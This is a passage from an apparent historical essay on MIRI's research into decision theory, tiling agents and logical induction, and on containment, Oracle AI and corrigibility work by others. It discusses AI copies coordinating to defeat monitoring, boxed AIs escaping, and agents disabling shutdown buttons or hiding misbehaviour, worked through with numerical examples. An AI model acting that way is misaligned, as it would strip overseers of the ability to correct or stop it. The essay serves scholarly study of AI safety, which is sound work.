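The work on copies is useful even to people who rely entirely on restraints. A developer might assign one copy of an AI to watch another and cut every connection between them. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies cooperate without exchanging a message because each knows how the other reasons. Two copies that both had the goal of escaping might coordinate in the same way, which would undermine the monitoring. Demski and colleagues mentioned coordination between powerful AIs as one reason for studying these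 theories.

The institute's preferred theories also do not make an agent safe by themselves. Demski and colleagues noted that a causal or evidential agent cannot credibly threaten costly retaliation, such as a nuclear counter-attack, because it would not follow through once deterrence had failed. An agent that keeps every commitment it would have wanted to make could carry out a threat as reliably as a promise. Whether this is good for people depends on the agent's goals, so decision theory does not reduce the need for value specification.

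The history gives some support to a rival explanation, that people worked on these puzzles because they enjoyed them. LessWrong writers contributed many of the ideas, including Dai's updateless decision theory and Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, which both first appeared as posts on the site in 2009. That community might have worked on such problems whatever it thought about confining AI. The belief that safety must come from goals better explains why an organisation concerned with AI risk regarded the work as part of its mission.

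### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent with an excellent decision rule may still be unable to justify handing control to a successor, because of a result in mathematical logic.

Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules that allow a computer to check proofs. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. Write □P for the statement that there is a proof of P in T. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is as follows:

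If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only when it already proves P. If T could prove the formula for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and T would then also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

For an AI that insists on proof, the trouble arises like this:

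1. The AI takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. It can prove that the successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
4. To approve the successor, it has to get from "there is a proof that the action is safe" to "the action is safe", for actions that it has not yet examined.
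5. Löb's theorem prevents it from taking this step in general.

The AI cannot avoid the problem by checking all of its successor's actions in advance, because it cannot predict every action of a successor smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. Trust in a smarter successor therefore has to rest on general facts about how it reasons.

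Giving the parent stronger axioms than the child gets around the obstacle, but only for a limited number of rewrites. If the first AI uses T plus the axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can approve only something weaker than itself. An AI that expected to rewrite itself a million times would need to start with a million extra layers of axioms, and its last descendant could not approve any further change.

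Löb's theorem can be an obstacle, but it can also help programs cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein reported on programs by Mihály Bárász and colleagues that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. The simplest kind cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, although they seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for the other. To see why, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of P, each program will find that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. This establishes □P → P, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P, so both cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program finds no such proof and defects too, so no opponent can exploit it.

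### What the tiling-agents paper achieved

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff circulated a draft that stated self-modification as a precise mathematical problem. They called an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They showed that the simplest model runs into an obstacle from Löb's theorem and found technical ways to avoid it. One used an endless chain of formal systems, each able to prove that the next is reliable, with an extra condition to keep the chain consistent.

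The draft dealt with agents that prove things about mostly predictable surroundings. It extended the model to partly unknown but deterministic environments, and offered what it called a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility. It left open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it is confident but not certain that a change is good, as any real AI would be.

Yudkowsky also described how an agent could trust its future versions too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it can prove today that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, it doesn't need to press it today. Tomorrow's version can reason the same way, as can every version after it, so the button never gets pressed. A good theory of self-trust must therefore let an agent rely on its successors without letting it postpone its task forever.

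Researchers implemented one piece of this work in software. In a 2015 paper listed by MIRI, they implemented the principle "if there is a proof of P, then P" in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of mathematics do not guarantee it exists. They designed the method to verify systems that can replace themselves. The work shows that the problem is concrete enough to program, but that trusting such proofs still requires stronger axioms.

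Tiling is the part of this research that depends most on the doctrine. An AI needs a reason to trust its successor only if it will make the changes by itself; if people examine and approve every new version, they are the ones who need that reason. Developers could also forbid the AI to alter its basic reasoning and allow it to improve only its knowledge and tools. If that restraint held, much of the obstacle would not arise.

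### From proof to probability

Work on the tiling problem continued after the institute's main mathematical programme ended. The *Tiling Agents* page on a LessWrong mirror lists posts on it from 2013 to 2024, including one from August 2024 in which Abram Demski announced that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, obtained basic tiling by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This avoids the obstacle because the agent does not need to turn "provably safe" into "safe" at each step. Payor said that the idea was not new and linked to a suggestion of it from 13 years earlier.

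Demski and colleagues instead gave up the requirement of proof. They cited Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had been less hopeful, writing that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Both can be right, because a system may avoid Löb's theorem and still have trouble reasoning about itself.

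In the 2025 paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The simplest theorem concerns the corrected version of Dai's theory, and its proof takes only a few lines. For any policy that includes a rewrite, such as a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, there is another in which the robot only pretends to use the iron, then behaves exactly as the altered robot would have. If the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same value, so the rewrite is never strictly better.

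The argument is neat, but its agent chooses its whole future at once and never has to trust anyone. A later theorem in the paper covers Dai's original version, which decides as it goes along. This agent does not know what its later choices will be, only that they will come from the same rule. To prove this theorem, Demski and colleagues had to assume that each rewrite changes just one response, that separate choices never interfere with each other, and that the agent can estimate how good its best future choice will be. They compared the last assumption to a chess player knowing how good his next move will be before knowing which move it is.

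The unsigned notes *Tiling Without Omniscience* loosen that last assumption. If the agent's estimate may be wrong by some amount, a rewrite may look better by up to that amount. The proof does not amplify the error, but the original result holds only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

These theorems all show that an agent would not strictly prefer to rewrite itself, but they don't rule out an indifferent agent doing so anyway. This is a considerable gap for safety, because an indifferent agent could lose a valuable property by accident or because somebody persuaded it to change.

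The 2025 work has a broader purpose than the doctrine would suggest. Demski and colleagues wanted to ensure that an AI has no motive to modify or remove its safeguards, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people. An AI that modifies itself could then preserve a respect for restraints as well as a set of values. They also asked when people could justifiably trust an AI's decisions, and when an AI would be content to let people make their own. They described their proofs as sketches and said that tiling theorems were still far from yielding significant practical advice.

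### Logical induction

An agent that reasons about its successor has to guess at the results of calculations it has not done. Standard probability theory doesn't account for such guesses. Soares and Fallenstein described a sealed box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is inside can reasonably be unsure where the ball will come out. But the theory assumes that anyone who knows the design also knows the result, however long it would take to work out, whereas real reasoners often know the design and still have to guess.

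In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The institute explained the method, called logical induction, by comparing it to a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price every day and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while limiting its losses. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

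Among statements that a particular, very distant decimal digit of π is a seven, about one in ten should be true, and no quick method is likely to identify which. If the reasoner keeps pricing a share that pays $1 if its statement is true at 20 cents, a trader can sell one share for each new digit and pay out about a tenth of the time. The trader makes an average of 10 cents a share, or about $100 after a thousand sales, and can keep doing this indefinitely. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner must bring its prices close to 10 cents long before it can calculate the digits.

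The algorithm works through a growing list of possible traders. It gives each a limited budget, combines their orders and looks for prices at which the combination cannot make a significant profit. The prices eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. The algorithm also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

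Logical induction was probably the institute's most complete theoretical success, because it turned a vague demand for reasonable mathematical guesses into a definition and an algorithm that meets it. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run and allow its early beliefs to be almost anything. This is a problem for an updateless agent, which relies on its original probabilities. Demski and colleagues pointed out that a logical inductor's original probabilities are practically arbitrary. Martín Soto and Demski had tried to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory in 2023, but they did not consider the resulting version of updateless theory very good, and they did not produce a theorem about tiling.

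The institute came to this problem by studying agents that reason about themselves, but a theory of how to guess the results of unfinished calculations would be useful whether or not safety has to come from an AI's goals. For example, someone inspecting a complex program also has to judge what it will do without running it to the end. In 2025, Demski and colleagues still used logical induction as the starting point for the theory they hoped to build. They also described an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that would let an updateless agent treat each change in its beliefs as an observation.

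### Embedded Agency

By 2018 the institute's researchers had several partly solved problems with no obvious common subject. Demski and Garrabrant brought them together in *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated series of posts that they later turned into a paper. They traced the problems to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it is trying to understand and change.

Older theories treat the learner or agent as separate from its world. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of learning considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions to get AIXI, an ideal agent that receives an input and sends an output at every turn. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that its own computer is part of the world, so it would see no special danger in an anvil hanging over that computer. Soares and Fallenstein asked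 what should replace Solomonoff's model for an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it.

Demski and Garrabrant divided the problems into four groups:

- **Decision theory.** This group includes the 2014 agenda's question about what an agent "could" have done.
- **Embedded world-models.** The agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, let alone one that includes itself.
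- **Robust delegation.** An agent must be able to hand over its purposes to a successor that is more capable. Tiling belongs here, along with value learning and corrigibility.
- **Subsystem alignment.** An agent's parts may end up working towards goals of their own.

An agent that reasons about its own choices can choose badly without making a logical error. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its program searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It proves that if it takes the ten, it will get nothing, so it takes the five. This makes the proved statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always counts as true. In some natural designs, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, by the same kind of reasoning that enabled two programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

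MIRI solved part of the problem of modelling other agents. To learn to predict its rivals, an agent must start by giving their real strategies some probability, which is difficult when each rival may be modelling it in turn. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" (2016) constructed a large class of strategies containing both every computable strategy and the ideal responses to them. It also showed that even ideal learners may never come to act optimally in an unknown environment. However, learners that act on a hypothesis drawn at random, with likelier hypotheses drawn more often, come close to a state in which no agent could gain much by changing strategy.

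*Embedded Agency* kept the priorities of the earlier research, and none of its four groups of problems is about containment or monitoring. The last group is closer to present-day AI than the others, because training may produce a system that pursues something other than the goal it was trained on. This could happen even if the designers had specified the right goal, so people who believe safety must come from goals have a strong reason to inspect the finished system. In 2025, Demski and colleagues attributed the main weaknesses of their tiling theorem to questions of embedded agency and limited computing power.

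### Clearing up confusion before building

MIRI's researchers thought that people who could not say what good reasoning is, even for a machine with unlimited computing power, were too confused to judge whether a practical machine was reasoning well. They therefore studied AIs that they did not expect anybody to build, such as one that proves theorems about its successor or one that trades shares in mathematical statements. MIRI wrote that for safety it would prefer a mathematical equation defining general intelligence to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge".

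Soares and Fallenstein also argued that people need the right concepts to judge research they hand over to machines. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a clever AI for better approximations to it and check whether the answer is the right kind of thing. Before probability theory existed, people could only have asked for good ways to revise their confidence, with no clear standard for judging the reply. The argument is persuasive where the missing concept is necessary, but it does not show that tiling or functional decision theory is such a concept.

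This theory is easy to criticize because it is far removed from the systems that companies train. A neural network has no list of axioms. Its developers do not write its decision rule or utility function and can't tell what rule it uses, so theorems about agents that know their own decision rule do not directly apply to it. Its self-improvement might also be less like a logician checking a proof than like the growth of an economy, in which many small changes add up without anyone approving the whole.

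People close to the institute saw this difficulty early. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought this would be very different from anything designed for safety from the beginning. The institute's researchers hoped to work out a better design, which would help only if somebody had time to use it or if its lessons applied to the kluge.

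Developers have since built self-modifying programs without waiting for proofs. According to *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), language models now routinely train on data they generated and rewrite the software that surrounds them. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. The title refers to the Gödel machine, but their system relies on test scores where a Gödel machine would need a proof. They found that the agents with the best scores were not always the ones whose later versions improved most, so they judged an agent by how well its descendants performed.

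That is a practical, empirical answer to a question close to the one about tiling. But the scores measure programming skill. Successive versions of an agent could score steadily higher while giving less weight to people's instructions, and a developer who looked only at the scores would not notice.

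## Containment and oversight research in the same years

While the institute worked on values, choice and self-reference, a few philosophers and computer scientists elsewhere studied how to contain or monitor a very capable AI. Like the institute, they had no advanced AI to experiment on. Most took the danger as seriously as the institute did, and several agreed that no form of containment would hold a superintelligence that tried to escape.

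### Chalmers and the leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that an invitation to the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think further about machines that design better machines. Wood (2009) called him the star speaker of the day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, a blog post from the morning after Chalmers's talk there.

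Chalmers divided the safeguards that could improve the chances of a good outcome into internal constraints, which concern how an AI is built and what it values, and external constraints, which concern its relations with people. This is nearly the same as the distinction between goals and restraints. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a far more extensive treatment of values. He considered an AI with provably good values an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect that the first advanced AI would be built that way.

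His main external constraint was to create early AIs in a simulated world and study them there before deciding whether to give them access to the real one. In the perfect version, which he called a "leakproof singularity", nothing gets out. He argued that this is impossible or at least pointless, because people have to observe an AI for it to be useful, and whatever they observe affects them. A superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed.

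Chalmers agreed with the institute up to this point but drew a different practical conclusion. He thought a leaky box could still work for a while on AIs at or slightly above the human level, and that people could use this period to find out what the AIs were like. Three of the seven maxims summarizing his advice concern external constraints. Yudkowsky had complained that safeguards deal with events long after an AI has started to go wrong, but Chalmers wanted them in place before anybody relied on the AI, to check its values.

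Chalmers's plan needs time, and he allowed decades for each step from human-level AI to superintelligence, although he thought years would also be a reasonable guess. Someone who expects the whole rise to take hours, as Yudkowsky did in his planning assumptions, can't count on a period of observation. Chalmers also pointed out that an AI in a simulated world can run only as fast as the host computer allows. This would limit any rapid self-improvement, which he didn't think was necessarily bad. He worried that if the simulated AIs were conscious, switching them off might be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing the simulation down instead.

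Chalmers also mentioned the economist Robin Hanson, who rejected the doctrine more directly. Hanson had argued in 2009 that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share people's values. Chalmers replied that an AI much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey the law.

### Oracle AI at Oxford

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the most thorough study of restraints from these years. The three Oxford researchers examined proposals for controlling an Oracle AI and criticised each of them in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Bostrom's 2003 paper shows that he already shared much of the doctrine.

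Stuart Armstrong explained the reasons for the work in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He raised the objection that there is no point in boxing an Oracle if a clever one can talk its way out of any box. His first answer was that imperfect precautions still remove some of the ways things can go wrong.

Armstrong's second answer was that a safe Oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts freely. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free-acting AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe Oracle stays where it is and answers accurately. He measured difficulty roughly, by the length of the shortest full description of what the designers want. Because human values need a long description, he estimated that a safe general AI would be many orders of magnitude harder than a safe Oracle, though he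 told readers not to take the measure too literally.

The institute's writers had argued that because human values are complex, researchers must find a way to get them into a machine. Armstrong started from much the same premise but concluded that researchers should look for a kind of AI that needs fewer of those values built in.

However, his own analysis makes the description look less simple. A rule that an Oracle must stay in its box has to define the Oracle, the box and what counts as staying inside, and copies or near-copies of the program make the Oracle harder to define. The rule also has to still work if the Oracle's theory of physics changes, the same difficulty de Blanc had found with goals.

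Armstrong wrote that physical restraints "should be implemented in all cases" but are not enough to make an Oracle safe. He found the other methods insufficient or problematic, and some of them dangerous. He also ranked the subjects for future research. He thought people probably already knew how to restrict what an Oracle can do, and that the checks meant to catch it misbehaving were probably too uncertain to rely on, so further study of either would probably bring only minor gains. He saw the most room for improvement in shaping the Oracle's goals.

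This judgement is close to the institute's own ranking, and Armstrong had studied restraints in detail. It would have given the institute a respectable reason to leave containment alone after 2012. But Armstrong based it on argument and did not test how well any check worked. The uncertainty of the checks could just as well be a reason to study them. In the same paper he noted that control methods in other fields had been extensively analysed in theory or refined over long practice, while those for AI had received little intensive study. He expected that a modest effort could bring much progress. His example was rigorously defining space and time for a machine, which is a problem about motivation, so he may not have meant the remark to cover boxes.

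### Confinement as a problem in computer security

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville came to the subject from computer security. In 2008 he had published a book on passwords and behavioural biometrics, the identification of people by how they act. His 2012 paper "Leakproofing the Singularity" borrowed Chalmers's phrase and appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had also published Chalmers's article. A symposium on Chalmers's article drew 26 contributions.

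*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarised the 2012 paper as an attempt to formalise AI boxing. Yampolskiy started from the "confinement problem" of earlier computer security research and defined the AI version as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation.

Yampolskiy then ranked levels of communication, from unrestricted to none, and recommended a middle level at which people ask only questions they could have answered without a superintelligence. For instance, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to investigate first. He argued that the AI only speeds up the work, because the researcher could in principle have found the better cure without it. But the AI does more than that if the money runs out after the first trial, because its recommendation has then determined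 which cure patients get.

James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy later presented *The AGI containment problem* (2016) at a conference on AGI in New York. They surveyed what it would take to test an AI safely when nobody knows its motives or abilities. They set out requirements, reviewed the available mechanisms and identified weaknesses that needed attention.

*The AGI Containment Problem* defined containment more broadly than most earlier work did. Its definition included keeping the AI from tampering with its environment without permission and protecting the observations people make during testing. Test results are of very little use if the system being tested can alter them. Under this definition, monitoring, testing, and any attempt to check whether an AI's goals are right all depend on containment.

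Babcock and colleagues also made a new objection to earlier proposals, that the measures were too burdensome for competing AI projects. Yudkowsky and Armstrong had objected that restraints were too weak. Babcock and colleagues argued that lighter measures could still reduce the risk. They recommended starting early, even if a worrying AI was decades away, so that developers would have time to fit containment into their usual tools and check it, without having to get everything right on the first attempt.

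This argument weakens the rival explanation that the institute had no capable systems to work on. Babcock and colleagues had none either, but they found enough existing technology to survey and enough gaps in it to justify a research programme. Their paper appeared sixteen months after the institute's agenda, but the argument for starting early depended little on anything that happened in between.

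The same three researchers continued with *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which later became a chapter in a 2019 book on engineering and ethics. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy thanked Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the investor Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures, for partly funding his work on AI safety. He did not say how much they gave or which papers they funded. Still, donors who worried about advanced AI were willing to support a researcher known for his work on confinement.

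### The survey that the institute published

In 2013 MIRI itself published a survey that took restraints seriously. Kaj Sotala, a former MIRI researcher, and Yampolskiy wrote it. MIRI said it was issuing the report because, at 60 pages with more than 250 references, it was too long for a journal. The draft, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, listed Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, as the third author, and the published version thanks him for extensive help. *Physica Scripta* eventually printed a 33-page version.

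Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals for dealing with the risk into action by society, external constraints and internal constraints. They reported a consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AIs but would be useless against a true superintelligence. They still saw value in confinement "as a first line of defense", and suggested that it might be worth developing cheap, easy-to-use confinement software for teams that produced an AGI unexpectedly. Such a team might not have invested much in security, but its AI might still be limited enough for a simple box to work.

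They were cautious about this recommendation. A team that used a few basic safeguards might feel it had done enough and take no further care. Confinement also doesn't stop another group from building an unconfined AI, and economic pressure would encourage every group to release its AI. For the medium term, they listed confinement among the most promising proposals, along with Oracle AI, regulation and the enhancement of human abilities. For the long term, they preferred value learning, if anyone could make it work, with AIs modelled on the human mind as a possible alternative.

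They gave more space to the subject ranked higher for the long term. In the journal version, external constraints take up about two pages and internal constraints about eight. The difference partly reflects the literature they had to review, and it looks larger because they counted Oracle AI as an internal constraint.

The survey also covered oversight of AIs by other AIs. In 2007 Armstrong had proposed a chain of systems between people and a superintelligence, with each system checking one slightly more capable than itself, so that nobody would have to understand a mind far above their own. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that this replaces one hard problem with several, and Armstrong had acknowledged that a single break in the chain could ruin it. If 20 links each judged the next one correctly 99% of the time, and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only about 82% of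 the time. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested a community of AIs of similar ability that police one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this might stop a single AI that went wrong, but would not help if most of the AIs shared a flaw.

Some proposals combined goals with restraints. Sotala and Yampolskiy used the term "motivational weaknesses" for features of an AI's goals that make it easier to control from outside without improving its values. Carl Shulman, who had co-written the institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, proposed goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI gets 99 points out of a possible 100 for cooperating with its operators, while rebellion earns it 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The AI should rebel only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. If control of the world were worth a million points to it, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough.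 However, an AI that wants to keep its 99 points also has a motive to hide any sign of misbehaviour.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought such weaknesses might be useful and were worth studying, but should not be relied on alone. Their publication, which carried the institute's name, thus recommended research on confinement, with reservations, about a year before the institute published an agenda that included no problem on confinement.

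### Oracles that gain nothing from being believed

Armstrong returned to Oracles in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), written with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. An Oracle may be able to influence the world through its answers even if it can do nothing else, so Armstrong and O'Rourke presented two designs intended to give useful answers without manipulating the people who read them. The low-bandwidth Oracle can transmit only a limited amount of information. The counterfactual Oracle chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it.

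A prediction about a bank shows why the second design might help. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing this year if nobody predicts anything, and the Oracle gets one point for a correct prediction. Suppose also that a public prediction of failure would make depositors withdraw their money and certainly cause the bank to fail, while a prediction of survival would change nothing. The Oracle's expected score is 0.9 points for predicting survival and 1 point for predicting failure, so it predicts failure, which causes the bank to fail. A counterfactual Oracle chooses the answer that would score best if nobody read it. The bank would then have a 90% chance of surviving, so this Oracle predicts survival.

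*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains how Armstrong and O'Rourke made the Oracle reason in this way. A separate part of the system sometimes withholds the answer from the users, and the Oracle is designed to always answer as if this will happen. The 2021 paper offers a variant in which answers are withheld only in the imaginary world the AI uses for planning. It also points out that people who ask about future dangers usually want a self-defeating prophecy, because they hope to act on the warning. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it suits that purpose well, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after the forecast comes out.

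An Oracle is by definition a restrained AI, but much of this work was about incentives. Armstrong had written in the companion paper that the gains would come from motivational control, and the counterfactual Oracle fits that advice. He also followed it in his work with the institute on shutdown.

### Corrigibility and the indifferent agent

Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of the institute wrote "Corrigibility" with Armstrong for a workshop at the 2015 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. They asked how to design a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. It should also keep this behaviour when it rewrites itself, and pass it on to any agents it builds.

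Ordinary utility functions fail this test. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for finishing its work and 10 for being shut down, and there is a 20% chance its operators will press the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 points. If it can disable the button and lose only one point, it expects 99, so it disables the button. Raising the reward for shutdown to, say, 150 points doesn't solve the problem, because the agent will then try to get its operators to press the button.

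Armstrong had suggested a remedy called utility indifference in 2010. The designers compensate the agent for being shut down by exactly the amount it loses. In symbols, the agent's utility is

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + c(a), if somebody does

where U_N is its normal utility function, U_S is the one for shutdown, and c(a) is the compensation after action *a*:

c(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

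E stands for the expected value. In the example the compensation is 100 − 10 = 90 points, which changes the agent's choice:

| Action | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 82 | 100 |
| Disable it, at a cost of 1 | 99 | 99 |

The agent now leaves the button alone, and would do so even if a press were almost certain. It also has no reason to provoke a press, because it expects 100 points whether or not the button is pressed.

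The four researchers judged this solution incomplete because the agent doesn't care whether the button works. It won't give up a point to sabotage the button or to maintain it. If the button breaks, the agent expects 99 points for repairing it and 100 for doing nothing, so it does nothing. If it builds a successor and including a shutdown function would slightly lower its expected score, it leaves the function out.

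The formula also makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button, because with the compensation included, the expected utility of each action reduces to E[U_N | no press, a]. Suppose the agent runs a warehouse that has a 10% chance of catching fire, and its operators will press the button if there is a fire. Sprinklers cost one point and would save goods worth 50 points in a fire, or five points on average. But if nobody presses the button, there has been no fire, so the agent treats the sprinklers as a waste of money.

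The researchers considered other proposals but found none that met all their requirements. They left the problem open, and others later studied learning systems that people can interrupt safely. Some of the gaps look smaller if people supervise the agent. Operators can inspect and repair the button, and an indifferent agent has no reason to interfere. They can also insist on checking any successor before it runs. The agent was required to maintain its own off switch and pass it on to successors because the institute's researchers expected it to rewrite itself unsupervised one day. That expectation led them to treat accepting shutdown mainly as a question of the agent's goals.

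### Weighing the comparison

The works on containment and Oracles discussed here make a short list:

| Work | Authors | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | 1 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | 3 | *Minds and Machines* |
| *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* | 1 | the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Yampolskiy, 2012 | 1 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
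| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013 | 2 | the institute's own report, then *Physica Scripta* |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2016 | 3 | an AGI conference in New York |
| *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, 2017 | 3 | a book chapter in 2019 |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017 | 2 | an online preprint |

Nine people wrote these eight works, and Armstrong or Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote all but one. The list is incomplete, since Babcock and colleagues also cited Paul Christiano, for example, but it is a fair indication of scale. By comparison, 35 researchers attended the institute's workshops in 2013 alone. Chalmers's article was by far the most philosophical of the eight and dealt with containment in only one part. The Australian National University's record of it lists 427 citations, but the abstract there emphasises the article's influence on how philosophers think about superintelligence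 and the uploading of minds.

By the end of 2014, only six of the nine had published anything on the list. Containing advanced AI therefore met the institute's requirement that a problem be uncrowded, even if ordinary computer security did not. The institute's leaders had good reason to know this, because they had published the survey.

The Oxford papers count against the strong form of the hypothesis. Bostrom and Armstrong thought that good motivations mattered most and that boxes would not be enough, yet they still wrote a long paper on restraints. People could therefore hold a view very close to the doctrine and still think containment deserved at least one study.

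Chalmers and Armstrong both had ties to the institute, though. Chalmers spoke at its conference and thanked Shulman and Michael Vassar, another member of its circle, for comments on his paper. Armstrong thanked Yudkowsky and Shulman. Both cited Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays when they argued that a clever AI could talk its way out. The institute's arguments had probably helped shape their view that restraints were inadequate, so their agreement is weaker support for those arguments than it seems.

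Their discouraging findings may also have justified leaving containment out of the 2014 agenda, but they can't explain why the institute had left it out of its 2010 list of research programmes. The findings were less discouraging about early systems, and Chalmers, Armstrong, and Sotala and Yampolskiy all thought restraints were worth having while an AI was still limited. A reader who cared mainly about superintelligence would have taken these papers as a reason to work on goals, while someone who expected a long period of moderately capable AI could have taken them as a reason to build better containers and tests.

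The researchers' training also seems to have shaped how they studied restraints. The philosophers examined boxes by argument, the researcher from computer security treated them as a security problem, and the institute's mathematicians turned an off switch into a problem about utility functions. This supports the rival explanation that the institute's agenda reflected who worked there, because a security engineer on its small staff might well have given containment a place on that agenda without rejecting the doctrine.

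The institute did consider restraints. *AI safety*, a set of slides by Armstrong on its website, lists nine possible approaches, including a boxed Oracle, a friendly utility function and the "tool AI" that the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky had recommended to the institute in 2012. Armstrong then described their flaws. The friendly utility function was also flawed, because somebody would have to write every human moral concept in code.

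## What insiders, reviewers and budgets say about the causes

Several people who chose the institute's research, or decided whether to fund it, explained their reasons. Some did so at the time, in interviews, blog comments and grant reports. Others did so after they knew how the work had turned out, and such recollections can make the history look tidier than it was. For example, the institute's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in January 2024 that it had turned to the alignment problem around 2003, although Yudkowsky had published a book-length text on the problem in 2001.

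### A small research effort before 2013

Bourgon also wrote that the institute concentrated on building communities from about 2006 to 2012. If so, the doctrine can have steered only a small research effort in those years, and an interview from February 2011 suggests how small it was. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jasen Murray and other staff to list everything the institute was doing. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books about rationality. Two colleagues were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and Michael Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. De Blanc was writing a conference paper. The visiting fellows were modelling friendliness, revising updateless decision theory, and also considering why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations.

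The staff put total spending at about $500,000 a year. The fellows programme, which seems to have included most of the technical work, cost about $15,000 a month, or 36% of the total. Since the fellows also did other things, research on goals and decision theory probably took no more than a third of the money.

The interview suggests that the institute could have afforded to study containment. Over the previous year, the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether more money would lead to more activity, the staff said they had no immediate plans for extra money. They paid de Blanc $1,500 a month plus room and board, so a containment researcher on the same terms would have cost $18,000 a year in salary.

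The staff said they worked on decision theory because they hoped to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI, a project that might one day cost several million dollars a year, and needed to know how a program could keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal. This reason combines the belief that safety must come from goals with the plan to build the AI themselves. If they had expected careless outsiders to build the first AGI, they would have had more reason to think about how to contain it.

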